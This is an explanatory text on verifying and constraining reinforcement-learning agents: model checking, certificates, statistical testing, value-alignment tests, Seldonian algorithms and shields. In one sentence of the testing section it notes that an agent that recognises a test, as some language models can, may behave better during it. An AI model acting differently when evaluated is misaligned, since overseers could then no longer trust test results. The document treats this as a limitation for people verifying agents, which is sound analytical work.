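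Even unlimited computing time can't make the gap between the bounds as small as desired for every undiscounted problem, although Bouton and colleagues write that it would. If it could, running the planner until the bounds were close would be a general method of approximating the best probability, which the undecidability result also rules out. Any bounds the planner reaches are still valid. In 10,000 simulated runs of a policy for another task, the success rate agreed with the lower bound.

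### Neural-network policies

A neural network adds no special difficulty if the model of the environment is finite and small enough. COOL-MC only needs to query the network for its action in each reachable state, and can ignore the network's internals. This method doesn't work when the inputs are continuous, such as distances and speeds, because no tool can query the network at every point.

Specialised network verifiers can check infinitely many inputs at once. A verifier might prove that a robot's network never outputs "accelerate" when an obstacle is less than a metre away. But as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) points out, the standard tools check a single forward pass, meaning one calculation from input to output. Whether the robot ever hits the obstacle depends on a long series of these calculations, with the robot moving between them.

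Recurrent networks are harder still to verify, because their output also depends on an internal memory of continuous numbers. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a full proof would have to cover every memory the network could reach, and that this problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. A worst-case proof that allowed any memory could also fail because of histories that never occur. The paper's method, RNN-ProVe, therefore considers only histories that are feasible in practice and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

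A verifier can check the network that controls a robot together with the dynamics, the equations that describe how the robot moves. Suppose a robot is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from a wall, and a network decides how far it moves forward on the next step. The verifier shows that for every distance in this range, the network moves the robot between 0.1 and 0.3 metres. The robot will then be between 0.7 and 1.1 metres from the wall. The verifier repeats the calculation from the new range, and if every range stays above zero, the robot can't hit the wall during those steps.

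This calculation is safe but can be very pessimistic. If the network moves the robot by exactly its distance minus 0.9 metres, the robot always ends up 0.9 metres from the wall. The simple calculation doesn't track how the movement depends on the distance, so its range doubles in width when the true range shrinks to a point. After several steps, the calculated range may include the wall even though the robot never goes near it. Better tools track more of this dependence but need more computation. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites one called NNV, built for systems that combine networks with physical dynamics.

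If chance also plays a part, a tool can divide the continuous space into regions and treat each as one state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* describes its approach as close to that of MOSAIC, which turns the network and its environment into a finite MDP in this way, sometimes with ranges instead of exact probabilities. The network may act differently at different points in a region, so the model checker must allow for all of those actions and report the worst case. Using smaller regions tightens this bound but makes the model larger.

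### Certificates

The other response avoids following the robot step by step. Instead, a designer looks for a certificate function $B$ that assigns a level of danger to each state and meets three conditions:

- $B(s) \ge 0$ in every state.
- $B(s) \ge 1$ in every violating state.
- $\mathbb{E}[B(s') \mid s] \le B(s)$ in every other state, where $s'$ is the next state under the policy.

If all three conditions hold, the probability that the robot ever violates the requirement is at most $B(s_0)$, its danger level in the initial state. The third condition means the danger level never rises on average. If the robot's chance of reaching a state where the level is at least 1 were greater than $B(s_0)$, the average level would have to rise above its starting value.

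For the robot in the lobby, we can set $B$ to 0.25 while it is crossing, 0 once it has finished and 1 if it has strayed. While the robot is crossing, the expected level after one step is 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.245. This is less than 0.25, so the certificate proves that the robot complies with the 25% limit, without our having to calculate the true probability of 20%. With the less favourable probabilities, the expected level is 0.89 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.2525, which exceeds 0.25, so the condition correctly fails.

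Certificates are more useful in continuous spaces, where there is no finite list of equations to solve. Suppose the robot drives along a corridor with walls one metre either side of the centre line. On each step, its controller halves its distance $e$ from the centre, and then a random push moves it sideways, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. Take $B(e) = e^2$, with $e$ in metres, so that $B$ is at least 1 at the walls. The expected value of $B$ after one step is $0.25e^2 + 0.0004$. Near the centre this is slightly more than $e^2$, so the third condition fails. A weaker version of the condition allows $B$ to rise by up to $c$ per step on average, and the risk over $T$ steps is then at most $B(s_0) + cT$. Here $c$ is 0.0004, so a robot that starts in the centre has at most a 4% chance of hitting a wall in 100 steps.

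If the pushes follow a normal distribution, the true risk is practically zero. The certificate is valid but weak, and a different function could prove a much tighter bound. Good certificates are hard to write by hand for complicated systems, so researchers train neural networks to represent them. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) cites a framework of this kind that Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues published in 2023. A learner proposes a certificate, sometimes together with a controller, and a separate checker looks for states where the conditions fail. The learner trains on those states and proposes a new certificate. Mistakes during training don't affect the proof, because it depends only on the final check.

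That check has to cover every point in the space, not just the points used for training. One way is to show that the conditions hold with some margin on a fine grid, then prove that the functions can't change enough between grid points to use up the margin. With 100 points along each dimension, this takes 10,000 checks in two dimensions but a trillion in six. A robot arm with six joints has twelve dimensions if the model includes each joint's angle and speed. Certificates can also cover agents that act on beliefs. Bouton and colleagues mention earlier work that uses them to check whether a given policy is safe, although that method can't find a policy.

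### What the proof covers

A proof of compliance is about the model, the formal requirement and the policy as the checker received it. The lobby and the slipping wheels show how the model can be wrong, and Bouton and colleagues' results seem to contain a minor example too. They required an agent on a 10-by-10 grid never to visit a certain cell, and explained that its random movements would eventually take it there whatever it did. The best probability of compliance should therefore be 0, but their table gives 0.0099. The model has 101 states for 100 cells, and 1/101 is about 0.0099, so the planner was probably counting runs that began in an extra state outside the grid.

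The requirement may also leave out part of what the owner wants. Bouton and colleagues first required that the rover never pick up a bad rock, and the planner quickly returned a policy that complies with probability 1. They point out that a rover can comply by never picking up any rocks. When they also required it to bring back a good rock, the best probability of compliance on the 7-by-7 grid fell to about 0.98, partly because all the rocks might be bad.

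The third limit matters most for learned policies. When software extracts a finite controller from a recurrent network, the proof applies to the controller, so the owner should install that. The network may behave differently in situations where the extraction was inexact. Similarly, a proof no longer applies if an engineer switches off a policy's randomness for deployment or trains a network further. Rerunning the checker on the new policy restores the guarantee if the policy still complies, and for a finite model this may take only seconds. Updating the model is usually slower, because somebody has to notice that the lobby has changed and measure the probabilities again.

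## What can be concluded from testing an agent?

An owner without a reliable model of the lobby can't prove anything about the robot, but can let it make trips and count the violations. The count isn't a proof, because the next trip may go differently, but the owner can use it to put a probable upper limit on the violation rate.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the robot breaks its requirement on a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

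$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred clean runs support a violation rate of at most 1%, and about 30,000 support a rate of at most 0.01%. At ten minutes a trip, 30,000 trips would take one robot about seven months of continuous driving. Testing the delivery robot's 5% limit on collisions takes only 59 clean trips.

However, requiring zero collisions rejects many good robots. A robot with a collision rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one collision in 59 trips. A longer test with at most two collisions in 124 trips also supports the 5% limit, and the 1% robot passes that test 87% of the time. The owner has to choose the number of trips and allowed collisions beforehand, because extending a test after a failure gives a bad robot extra chances to pass.

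The 95% is a property of the test, and means that a robot whose rate is above the limit passes at most 5% of the time. If many bad robots are tested, however, some may pass by chance. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies that all break the rule on 1% of runs, and tests each on 300 runs. The chance that at least one has a clean record is 63%, and the engineer will naturally install that one. To correct for this, the engineer can divide the 5% among the 20 policies, so that each bad policy has at most a 0.25% chance of passing. Each policy then needs about 600 clean runs instead of 300.

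### How the calculation can go wrong

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent, that the robot meets the same mix of situations in use as in the test, that its policy doesn't change, and that somebody notices every violation.

Trips on the same day share a crowd, a floor and a battery, so they may not be independent. In the extreme case, a day's trips either all go well or all go badly. A robot that makes 30 trips a day for ten days would then provide ten independent observations instead of 300, and the upper limit would be 26% instead of 1%.

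Test results can be similarly misleading if the test conditions differ from those in use. If all 300 test trips took place at night and a fifth of the trips in use take place during the day, the owner has no evidence about the daytime trips. The overall violation rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%. Testing on a random sample of real trips avoids the problem until the building changes.

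A change in the building can also change a planning agent's policy, as when clearing the corridor made the delivery robot switch routes. The agents described by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues adjust their multipliers after deployment, so their early trips don't reliably predict later ones. An agent that recognises a test, as some language models can, may behave better during it.

Missed violations proportionally raise the upper limit that testing can place on the violation rate. If the bumper sensor registers only half of all collisions, 300 apparently clean trips support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. The limit may be higher still when people judge violations by eye. Evidence from simulated care tasks suggests this, because human ratings there matched measured success poorly.

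### A driver's test for agents

A driving examiner watches a few manoeuvres and infers how the candidate will drive elsewhere. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a similar "driver's test" for agents, meaning a short set of questions that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones. They define alignment by the tester's reward function $R$. An agent's policy $\pi'$ is $\varepsilon$-value aligned if

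$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can earn from $s$, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is what the agent's policy earns. Alignment is exact when $\varepsilon = 0$.

Passing such a test implies compliance only if the tester's reward expresses the requirement. Even then, a test that allows some tolerance in the score can pass an agent that violates the requirement. The delivery robot's violating policy, for example, scored almost as well as its compliant one.

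If the tester can only ask what the agent would do in particular states, they cannot establish exact alignment with any finite number of questions. An agent that picks its actions at random might answer every question correctly by chance and then act differently. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is rational, meaning that in every state it takes only actions that maximise its expected total of some reward $R'$. They also assume that $R$ and $R'$ are weighted sums of the same known features, such as minutes and collisions.

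With these assumptions, the test only has to examine the agent's weights, $w'$. Take a state $s$, an action $a$ that is optimal for the tester and an action $b$ that isn't. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the list of expected discounted feature totals if the agent takes $a$ and then follows the tester's best policy. The agent passes if

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

for every such combination. Each inequality confines the weights to a half-space, as in Shi and Knox's method of fitting weights to comparisons. If the agent's weights lie in all of the half-spaces, every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the tester. The inequality has to be strict because of ties. An agent whose reward is zero everywhere is rational whatever it does, and a test that accepted equality would pass it.

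Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. Suppose the delivery robot loses $u$ for each minute and $v$ for each collision, and its building has three places where it must choose between a short cut and a detour. Ignoring discounting, the owner's preferred choices give these conditions:

| Short cut | Extra minutes on the detour | Collisions the detour avoids | Owner prefers | Condition on the robot |
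|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 0.09 | Detour | $v > 66.7u$ |
| Loading bay | 3 | 0.06 | Detour | $v > 50u$ |
| Courtyard | 12 | 0.09 | Short cut | $v < 133.3u$ |

Any robot that meets the corridor and courtyard conditions also meets the loading-bay condition, so the tester can leave that one out. In larger problems, software finds redundant conditions by linear programming. It removes one condition, looks for weights that violate it but satisfy all the others, and discards it for good if there are none. The owner of the delivery robot can test it with two questions, without finding out its exact weights.

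The number of questions also depends on what the agent can answer. Here $k$ is the number of weights, and $d$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to:

| The tester can ask for | Questions needed for exact alignment |
|---|---|
| The agent's weights | 1 |
| The agent's reward in a chosen state | At most $k$ |
| The total reward the agent expects from a chosen state or action | At most $k(d+1)$ |
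| The agent's preference between two trajectories | Enough to reproduce the half-spaces; with random pairs, the number grows logarithmically with the accuracy required |
| The agent's action in a chosen state | No finite number is enough |

### How well the test works

Brown and colleagues first tried the tests in gridworlds. In one, an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each ordinary square and 50 for each square of water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational agent in this gridworld. One checks whether the agent would rather reach the goal than wander over more ordinary squares, and the other checks whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

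They also tried three heuristics for testers who can only ask about actions. Each heuristic selects some states and checks whether the agent's actions in them are optimal for the tester. The heuristics never fail an aligned agent, but they can pass a misaligned one. The critical-states heuristic selects states where the best action is much better than the average one. SCOT, which comes from research on teaching machines by example, selects states along the trajectories that would teach a learner most about the tester's reward. ARP-bb selects only the states that produced the non-redundant half-spaces.

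On random grids with misaligned agents, asking for weights or preferences gave perfect accuracy. SCOT was nearly perfect, with occasional false positives. ARP-bb needed fewer questions than SCOT but passed more misaligned agents. The critical-states heuristic needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward did not become more complicated. Its results also depended heavily on how much better the best action had to be for a state to count as critical.

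Every agent in this experiment followed an optimal policy for some reward built from the shared features, as the test assumes, but trained agents often don't. A neural network may have learned the task everywhere except in one corner of the grid. It could then answer every question correctly and still go wrong in that corner. The tester relies on the agent being rational to generalise from its answers, but the test doesn't check whether it is.

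The driving experiment did not assume that the tester can write down a reward. An algorithm asked a simulated person to choose between pairs of car trajectories, estimated the person's reward, and turned the choices into a test. It left out pairs whose estimated difference in value was below $\varepsilon$, since a slightly different but acceptable agent might answer those differently. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 questions the person had answered. A reward counted as aligned if it agreed with the person's true reward on more than a thousand questions of the same kind, after the same filtering by $\varepsilon$. The result therefore shows that a few answers can predict many others, but not how a car would drive.

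With real human answers, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of rewards chosen so that roughly half were aligned. This was a small pilot in which Brown and colleagues answered the questions themselves. They labelled a reward as aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable, and they acknowledge that this ignores states a reasonable car rarely reaches. Raising $\varepsilon$ removed unreliable questions, so the test rejected fewer aligned rewards, but above about 1.0 the extra false positives outweighed this benefit.

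### Two questions for infinitely many environments

A robot that passes a test in one building may fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions are enough to verify $\varepsilon$-value alignment across all environments with the same states and tester's reward, even if the actions and transition probabilities differ.

The tester rescales its reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, then builds two artificial environments. In any state except the best and worst, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $\alpha$ and to the worst state otherwise. The tester sets $\alpha$ slightly below each state's worth in the first environment and slightly above it in the second. For example, if a state is worth 0.6, an agent that shares the tester's reward should stay when $\alpha$ is 0.55 and gamble when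 it is 0.65. An agent that always stays in the first environment and always gambles in the second must value every state almost as the tester does.

The gap on each side is $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An error of that size on every step adds up to at most $\varepsilon/2$ over an unlimited future. The agent may overvalue its own policy by $\varepsilon/2$ and undervalue the tester's best policy by the same amount, so it loses at most $\varepsilon$.

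Each "question", however, requires the agent's entire policy in a new environment, so with a million states the two questions require about two million actions. The tester must also be able to build environments in which the agent can stay anywhere forever or jump to the best state, and the agent must act rationally in them, with the same reward as elsewhere. Few testers of physical robots could use the theorem, though it does show that the number of environments isn't the obstacle.

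### Algorithms that can decline to return a policy

Testing can also be part of training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose algorithms that return a result only when there is enough evidence that it meets the user's requirement. They published the idea in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, and require that

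$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is what the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as violations. For the delivery robot, $g$ would be the collision rate minus 0.05. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$ but doesn't have to set a penalty weight. An earlier algorithm, from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, gave this kind of guarantee only for a minimum level of performance.

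The general method splits the data into two parts, uses the first to find a promising candidate, and tests that candidate once on the second. If the upper confidence limit on $g$ is at most zero, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Keeping the test data separate avoids the problem of the engineer with 20 policies, because a candidate that looked good by luck on the first part has no advantage on the second.

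When the data come from an older policy, the algorithm can estimate a new policy's results by importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to produce it. Suppose the old policy chose the robot's route by tossing a coin, and the new one would take the corridor only a quarter of the time. Each corridor trip then counts as half a trip, and each long trip counts as one and a half. The estimated collision rate is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.5 = 3.25%, which is the new policy's true rate. If the 100 trips in the test data give this estimate, the upper limit from a t-test is about 5.8%, and the algorithm does not return the policy. With 400 trips, the limit is about 4.5%, and the algorithm returns it.

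Thomas and colleagues tried the method with separate test data by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. They required the average errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with 95% confidence. The difference was 0.27 or 0.28 with three standard methods and 0.03 with the Seldonian method. Adding a penalty to the objective gave a difference of 0.26 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.04 with a weight of 1, so its success depended on the weight. The Seldonian algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but each run left out only one student, so the runs shared almost all their data and are far from independent tests.

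The second experiment concerned a policy for treating diabetes. Two numbers determine how much insulin a patient injects before a meal, and a doctor suggests a range for each. The algorithm had records of a simulated patient whose numbers varied at random within those ranges, and it could choose any of 27 narrower pairs of ranges. It could make a change only with 95% confidence that dangerously low blood sugar wouldn't become more common. Because there were so few candidates, it tested all of them on the same data, instead of holding some back, and divided the allowed 5% chance of error among the tests.

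Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a treatment that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found a better treatment with a month of data, often with 100 to 150 days, and almost always with six months. A standard algorithm always changed the treatment, and with little data it often made low blood sugar more common, although its reward penalised this. The standard algorithm's failure rate dropped below 5% with about 75 days of data. The guarantee therefore delayed improvements by a month or two. By the 3/n rule, 200 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1.5%, and only for this simulated patient, which Thomas and colleagues chose to show that such failures can occur.

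Both experiments used t-tests, which assume that averages are roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on this assumption quasi-Seldonian. On an artificial prediction problem, the t-test version needed about 1,500 data points to return a solution more often than not, while a strict version needed about 500,000. This is a strong practical argument for using the t-test, but the approximation is poor when violations are rare. After ten trips without a collision, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test gives an upper limit of 0% on the collision rate, whereas the exact calculation gives 26%.

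The guarantee limits only how often the algorithm returns a violating policy, and "No Solution Found" never counts as a failure. If no candidate can meet the requirement, the algorithm will return "No Solution Found" at least 95% of the time, but any policy it does return will violate the requirement. An owner who keeps rerunning the algorithm with new candidates on the same test data will eventually get such a policy.

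The data must also be reliable. Ozisik and Thomas found in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a couple of these methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. This is unsurprising because importance sampling can give one run the weight of hundreds if it is rare under the old policy but common under the new one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same three steps to training on human feedback. However, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies only the solutions it returns and can't regulate a policy someone else has trained. The policy's owner could still run the final test, but would learn only whether to accept the policy.

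### Can people judge a plan from an explanation?

An owner may also want to check a single plan before the robot carries it out. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) tests whether explanations help people do this. In its scenario, a robot delivers a package while trying to limit travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas.

The explanation compares the robot's plan with alternatives the robot rejected. For each objective, the software solves a constrained MDP to look for a plan that does better on that objective without needless losses on the others. It then fills in a template with the comparison. For the delivery robot's long route, the explanation would be that the corridor saves six minutes but raises the expected number of collisions from 0.01 to 0.10, and that the robot rejected the corridor because the time saved wasn't worth the extra collisions.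 If no plan does better on an objective, the explanation includes that too.

The experiment had 99 participants, recruited online. Each received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether each of three plans was the best available at those prices. Half of the plans in the study were the best, and the robot had computed the other half using different prices. All the participants saw each plan's route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 also saw the explanation.

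The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with an explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper describes these participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds exaggerate the difference. Its regression implies these success rates for a typical participant:

| Plan | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the participant's prices | 68% | 89% |
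| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance at recognising a plan that didn't match their preferences, and they were just as confident about those plans as about the ones that did match. Explanations raised their confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but confidence still didn't depend on whether the plan matched. This is a reason for caution about studies that measure only how people feel about explanations. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), for example, asked people how well they understood an explanation, whether they trusted it and which explanation they preferred.

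The task was easier than a real owner's in one respect, because participants could use a calculator and had exact prices, which owners rarely know. With an explanation, participants could add up the cost of each alternative and see whether any was cheaper than the robot's plan. An owner with a 5% limit on collisions doesn't need prices, since they can compare the plan's expected collision rate with the limit, provided that rate is accurate. But the explanation takes the rate from the planner's own model, so an error in the model affects both the plan and the explanation.

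This kind of review also works poorly when bad plans are rare. If the same success rates applied to 1,000 plans, 10 of them bad, reviewers with explanations would reject seven or eight bad plans and about 110 good ones. Without explanations, they would reject four bad plans and about 320 good ones.

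## How can an agent be limited to policies that comply?

All the methods so far leave the agent free to choose a policy that breaks the requirement. Reward weights and multipliers try to make such a policy score badly, while proofs, tests and explanations try to catch it before it does harm. An owner can also reverse the order, by first fixing a set $\Pi_{\text{ok}}$ of compliant policies and then letting the agent maximise its reward within that set:

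$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{ok}}} V(\pi).$$

This problem is almost the same as a constrained MDP, but a learner that solves a constrained MDP with Lagrange multipliers searches among all policies and relies on a penalty to bring it back within the limit. An agent limited to compliant policies can't choose any others, so it meets the requirement even if a badly chosen reward makes it perform poorly.

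The crudest way to limit the delivery robot to compliant policies is to delete the short route from its map. The robot then takes the long route on every trip and collides on 1% of them, whether its owner sets the weight on collisions at 0, 20 or 70. But trips take ten minutes, whereas a robot that took the short route on 4 trips in 9 would average 7.33 minutes and still meet the 5% limit. Much of the research on restricted policies is about forbidding less while still guaranteeing compliance.

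### Working out what to forbid

A shield is a component that permits only actions after which the agent can still meet the requirement. Suppose the robot works in another corridor, a row of six cells numbered 0 to 5. On each step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving right in cell 5 leaves it where it is. Cell 0 is the edge of a loading dock, so the robot must never enter it. Ice covers cell 1 and carries the robot into cell 0 whichever way it tries to move.

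The obvious rule, banning any move that ends in cell 0, takes effect too late. It lets the robot move left from cell 2 to cell 1, because cell 1 isn't itself off limits. But both moves from cell 1 end in cell 0, so the robot then has no permitted move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it gets there.

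A shield therefore works backwards from the violation. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all cells that aren't off limits, and repeatedly removes any cell from which the robot can't be sure of staying in the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible results in } W_k \,\}.$$

| Round | Cells left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Cell 0 is off limits |
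| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Both moves from cell 1 end in cell 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Every remaining cell has a move that stays in the set |

The calculation stops when a round removes nothing. In each remaining cell, the shield permits the moves that are certain to keep the robot in the set. It bans only the move left from cell 2, and the robot can make any move in the rest of the corridor.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this calculation as a game against the environment in which each action has the worst result that the model allows. The model must therefore include every possible result, but not its probability. This kind of shield avoids the problem in the crowded lobby, where an error of one percentage point in a probability invalidated a proof of compliance.

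A shield can block actions that a person might not realise would lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can be closed, and the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules and the flow rates, so nobody has to specify it.

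### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. First, as long as the environment does only what the model allows, the agent never violates the requirement and always has at least one permitted action. This holds for any learning algorithm, from the first step of training. Second, the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

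The agent can still learn in the usual way, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in an MDP will therefore find the best one that the shield permits. If the rule depends on what has already happened, the shield also tracks the state of the rule's automaton, and the agent needs to observe that state too.

These guarantees cover only safety requirements, which an agent breaks at some definite moment. "Never enter cell 0" is one, but "eventually deliver the parcel" is not, because a robot that hasn't delivered yet may still do so. A robot that stays in cell 5 forever satisfies the shield without delivering anything, so the incentive to deliver still has to come from the reward.

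### Before the choice or after it

A shield can filter the agent's options before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. In cell 2, a filtering shield allows the robot only to move right. If the robot chooses to move left there, a correcting shield moves it right instead.

Filtering needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions at each step. Correcting works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that its owner can't retrain, but it is harder to decide what the agent should learn from a correction. If the agent credits the reward to the action it proposed, it may learn that moving left from cell 2 is safe, because the corrected move has always taken it safely to cell 3. If it gets a penalty instead, it will usually learn to avoid the move, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. In both cases the shield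 has to stay on after training, even if the robot has never had an accident, because it might soon have one without the shield.

The designer of a correcting shield must also choose the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action the agent values most. Alternatively, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one it permits.

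### Training with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a video game and the water tank. Pranger and Könighofer used two grid worlds and averaged each result over five training runs. These are their clearest comparisons, which they report as curves instead of exact rates:

| Task | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Car driving round a block without hitting walls (2017) | Reward rises, but the car is still crashing at the end | No crashes, and reward rises faster |
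| Grid with slippery tiles next to lava (2026) | Reasonable reward, but violations continue throughout training | High reward early on, with a few violations |
| Grid with a patrolling opponent (2026) | Low reward, and the opponent keeps catching the agent | The agent soon learns to reach the goal and keeps avoiding the opponent |

In the video game, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. But a shield doesn't always lead to the best policy in practice. In one of the 2017 grid worlds, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest path.

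A shield can increase reward in these tasks because violations reduce reward, and a shielded agent does not have to learn to avoid them. When breaking the rule increases reward, a shield should lower reward, as it seems to have done in the RECREG comparison with Lagrangian agents.

The shields in these grid worlds also had exact models, because Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model automatically from the environment's own definition. This isn't possible for a real building. The experiments therefore show how a shield affects learning when its model is correct.

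### Programs with choices left open

Another way to restrict an agent is to write most of its policy as a program and leave gaps for the agent to fill. Suppose the robot must check the fire door exactly once a day by driving through the corridor. A suitable program is "in the morning, choose either route, and in the afternoon, take the other one". No Markov reward over mornings and afternoons can express this rule, but the program can, because the current position in the program records which route the robot took that morning.

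The robot then only has to learn the morning choice. Suppose the corridor takes 4 minutes in the morning and 7 in the afternoon, when it is busier, while the long route always takes 10. Using the corridor in the morning and the long route in the afternoon takes 14 minutes in total, and the reverse takes 17. With a faulty reward, the robot might take three minutes longer, but it would still check the door once a day.

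Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, developed this idea for MDPs. Their programs are finite machines that can take an action, call another machine, make a choice or stop. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* explains that the programmer inserts a choice wherever they don't know which action is right. Parr and Russell prove that combining the machine with the environment gives a new MDP, and that the best policy for this MDP is the best policy that follows the program in the original environment. The new MDP needs states only for the points where the agent has a choice, so it may be much smaller.

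Parr and Russell tested this on a maze with about 3,600 states. Under their program, the agent picked a direction, followed the hallway to the next junction and chose among four ways of getting round obstacles. With a known model, a standard algorithm took 4,544 seconds to find the optimal policy. With the program, finding a good policy took 185 seconds, plus 866 to build the new MDP. The difference was larger when the agent had to learn by trial and error. A learner without the program needed 9 million steps to match what a learner with it achieved in 270,000, and even after 20 million steps it did not do as well as the learner with the program. Parr and Russell point out that these gains reflect the knowledge in the program.

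The learning version needs no model of the environment and still follows the program from the start, because the program restricts only which actions the agent attempts, not their outcomes. One example is the program "repeatedly choose right or down". In the example maze, a fifth of all moves go sideways from the intended direction, so an agent that only tries to go right will sometimes go up. It has still followed the program, but an owner who wanted it never to enter the row above would also need a shield.

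Classical planners search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, assuming every action has a known result. *Exploiting Procedural Domain Control Knowledge in State-of-the-Art Planners* (Baier, Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) shows how a user can restrict these planners with programs built from sequences, loops, conditions and choices left to the planner. For trucks that deliver packages, a program might require each truck to unload everything, deliver whatever has arrived, load what it can and drive to the destination of one of its packages. The planner chooses the packages and destinations.

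Baier and colleagues' software encodes the program in the planning problem. It adds a variable that records the current position in the program, and makes each action available only at positions where the program allows it. An ordinary planner can then solve the new problem without being given the program separately. Baier and colleagues prove that the solutions, once the bookkeeping steps are removed, are exactly the plans that reach the original goal and follow the program.

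They tried this on 30 problems in each of three domains. With one of their search methods, the programs increased the number of solved problems from 9 to 15 for the trucks, from 10 to 28 for planetary rovers and from 18 to 20 for storage. The plans were generally shorter too. But the programs still need a good search method, since a planner that followed the truck program and otherwise searched blindly solved only 3 problems.

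These programs contained good advice, but an owner's requirement may rule out the plans a planner would find most easily. Baier and colleagues looked at this briefly by limiting storage plans to a single hoist. In some of those problems, a search method that considered the program when estimating the remaining work was orders of magnitude faster than one that ignored it.

### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

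A shield can't list all the permitted speeds or steering angles, because there are infinitely many. It can instead describe the set $A(s)$ of permitted actions in state $s$, and replace the agent's choice with the closest member of that set:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a \in A(s)} \lVert a - a_{\text{agent}} \rVert^2.$$

For example, suppose the robot must stay within 1 metre of a corridor's centre line. On each step it can shift sideways by up to 20 centimetres, and bumps in the floor can move it sideways by up to 5 more in either direction. When it is 90 centimetres to the right of the line, it can safely shift at most 5 centimetres further right, because a bump could add another 5. If the agent chooses a shift of 15 centimetres to the right, the shield reduces it to 5, but it leaves a shift of 3 unchanged.

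The designer fixes the set of safe positions and the largest possible push, and the agent optimises the requests it makes. The proof is a check that, from every safe position, some action keeps the robot in a safe position under any push up to that limit. Here, steering towards the centre always works. Engineers call a set with this property a controlled invariant set.

If the robot has momentum, the safe set must cover combinations of position and speed, not just positions. A robot travelling at 2 metres a second that can slow down by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but like the robot on the ice, it can no longer stop in time.

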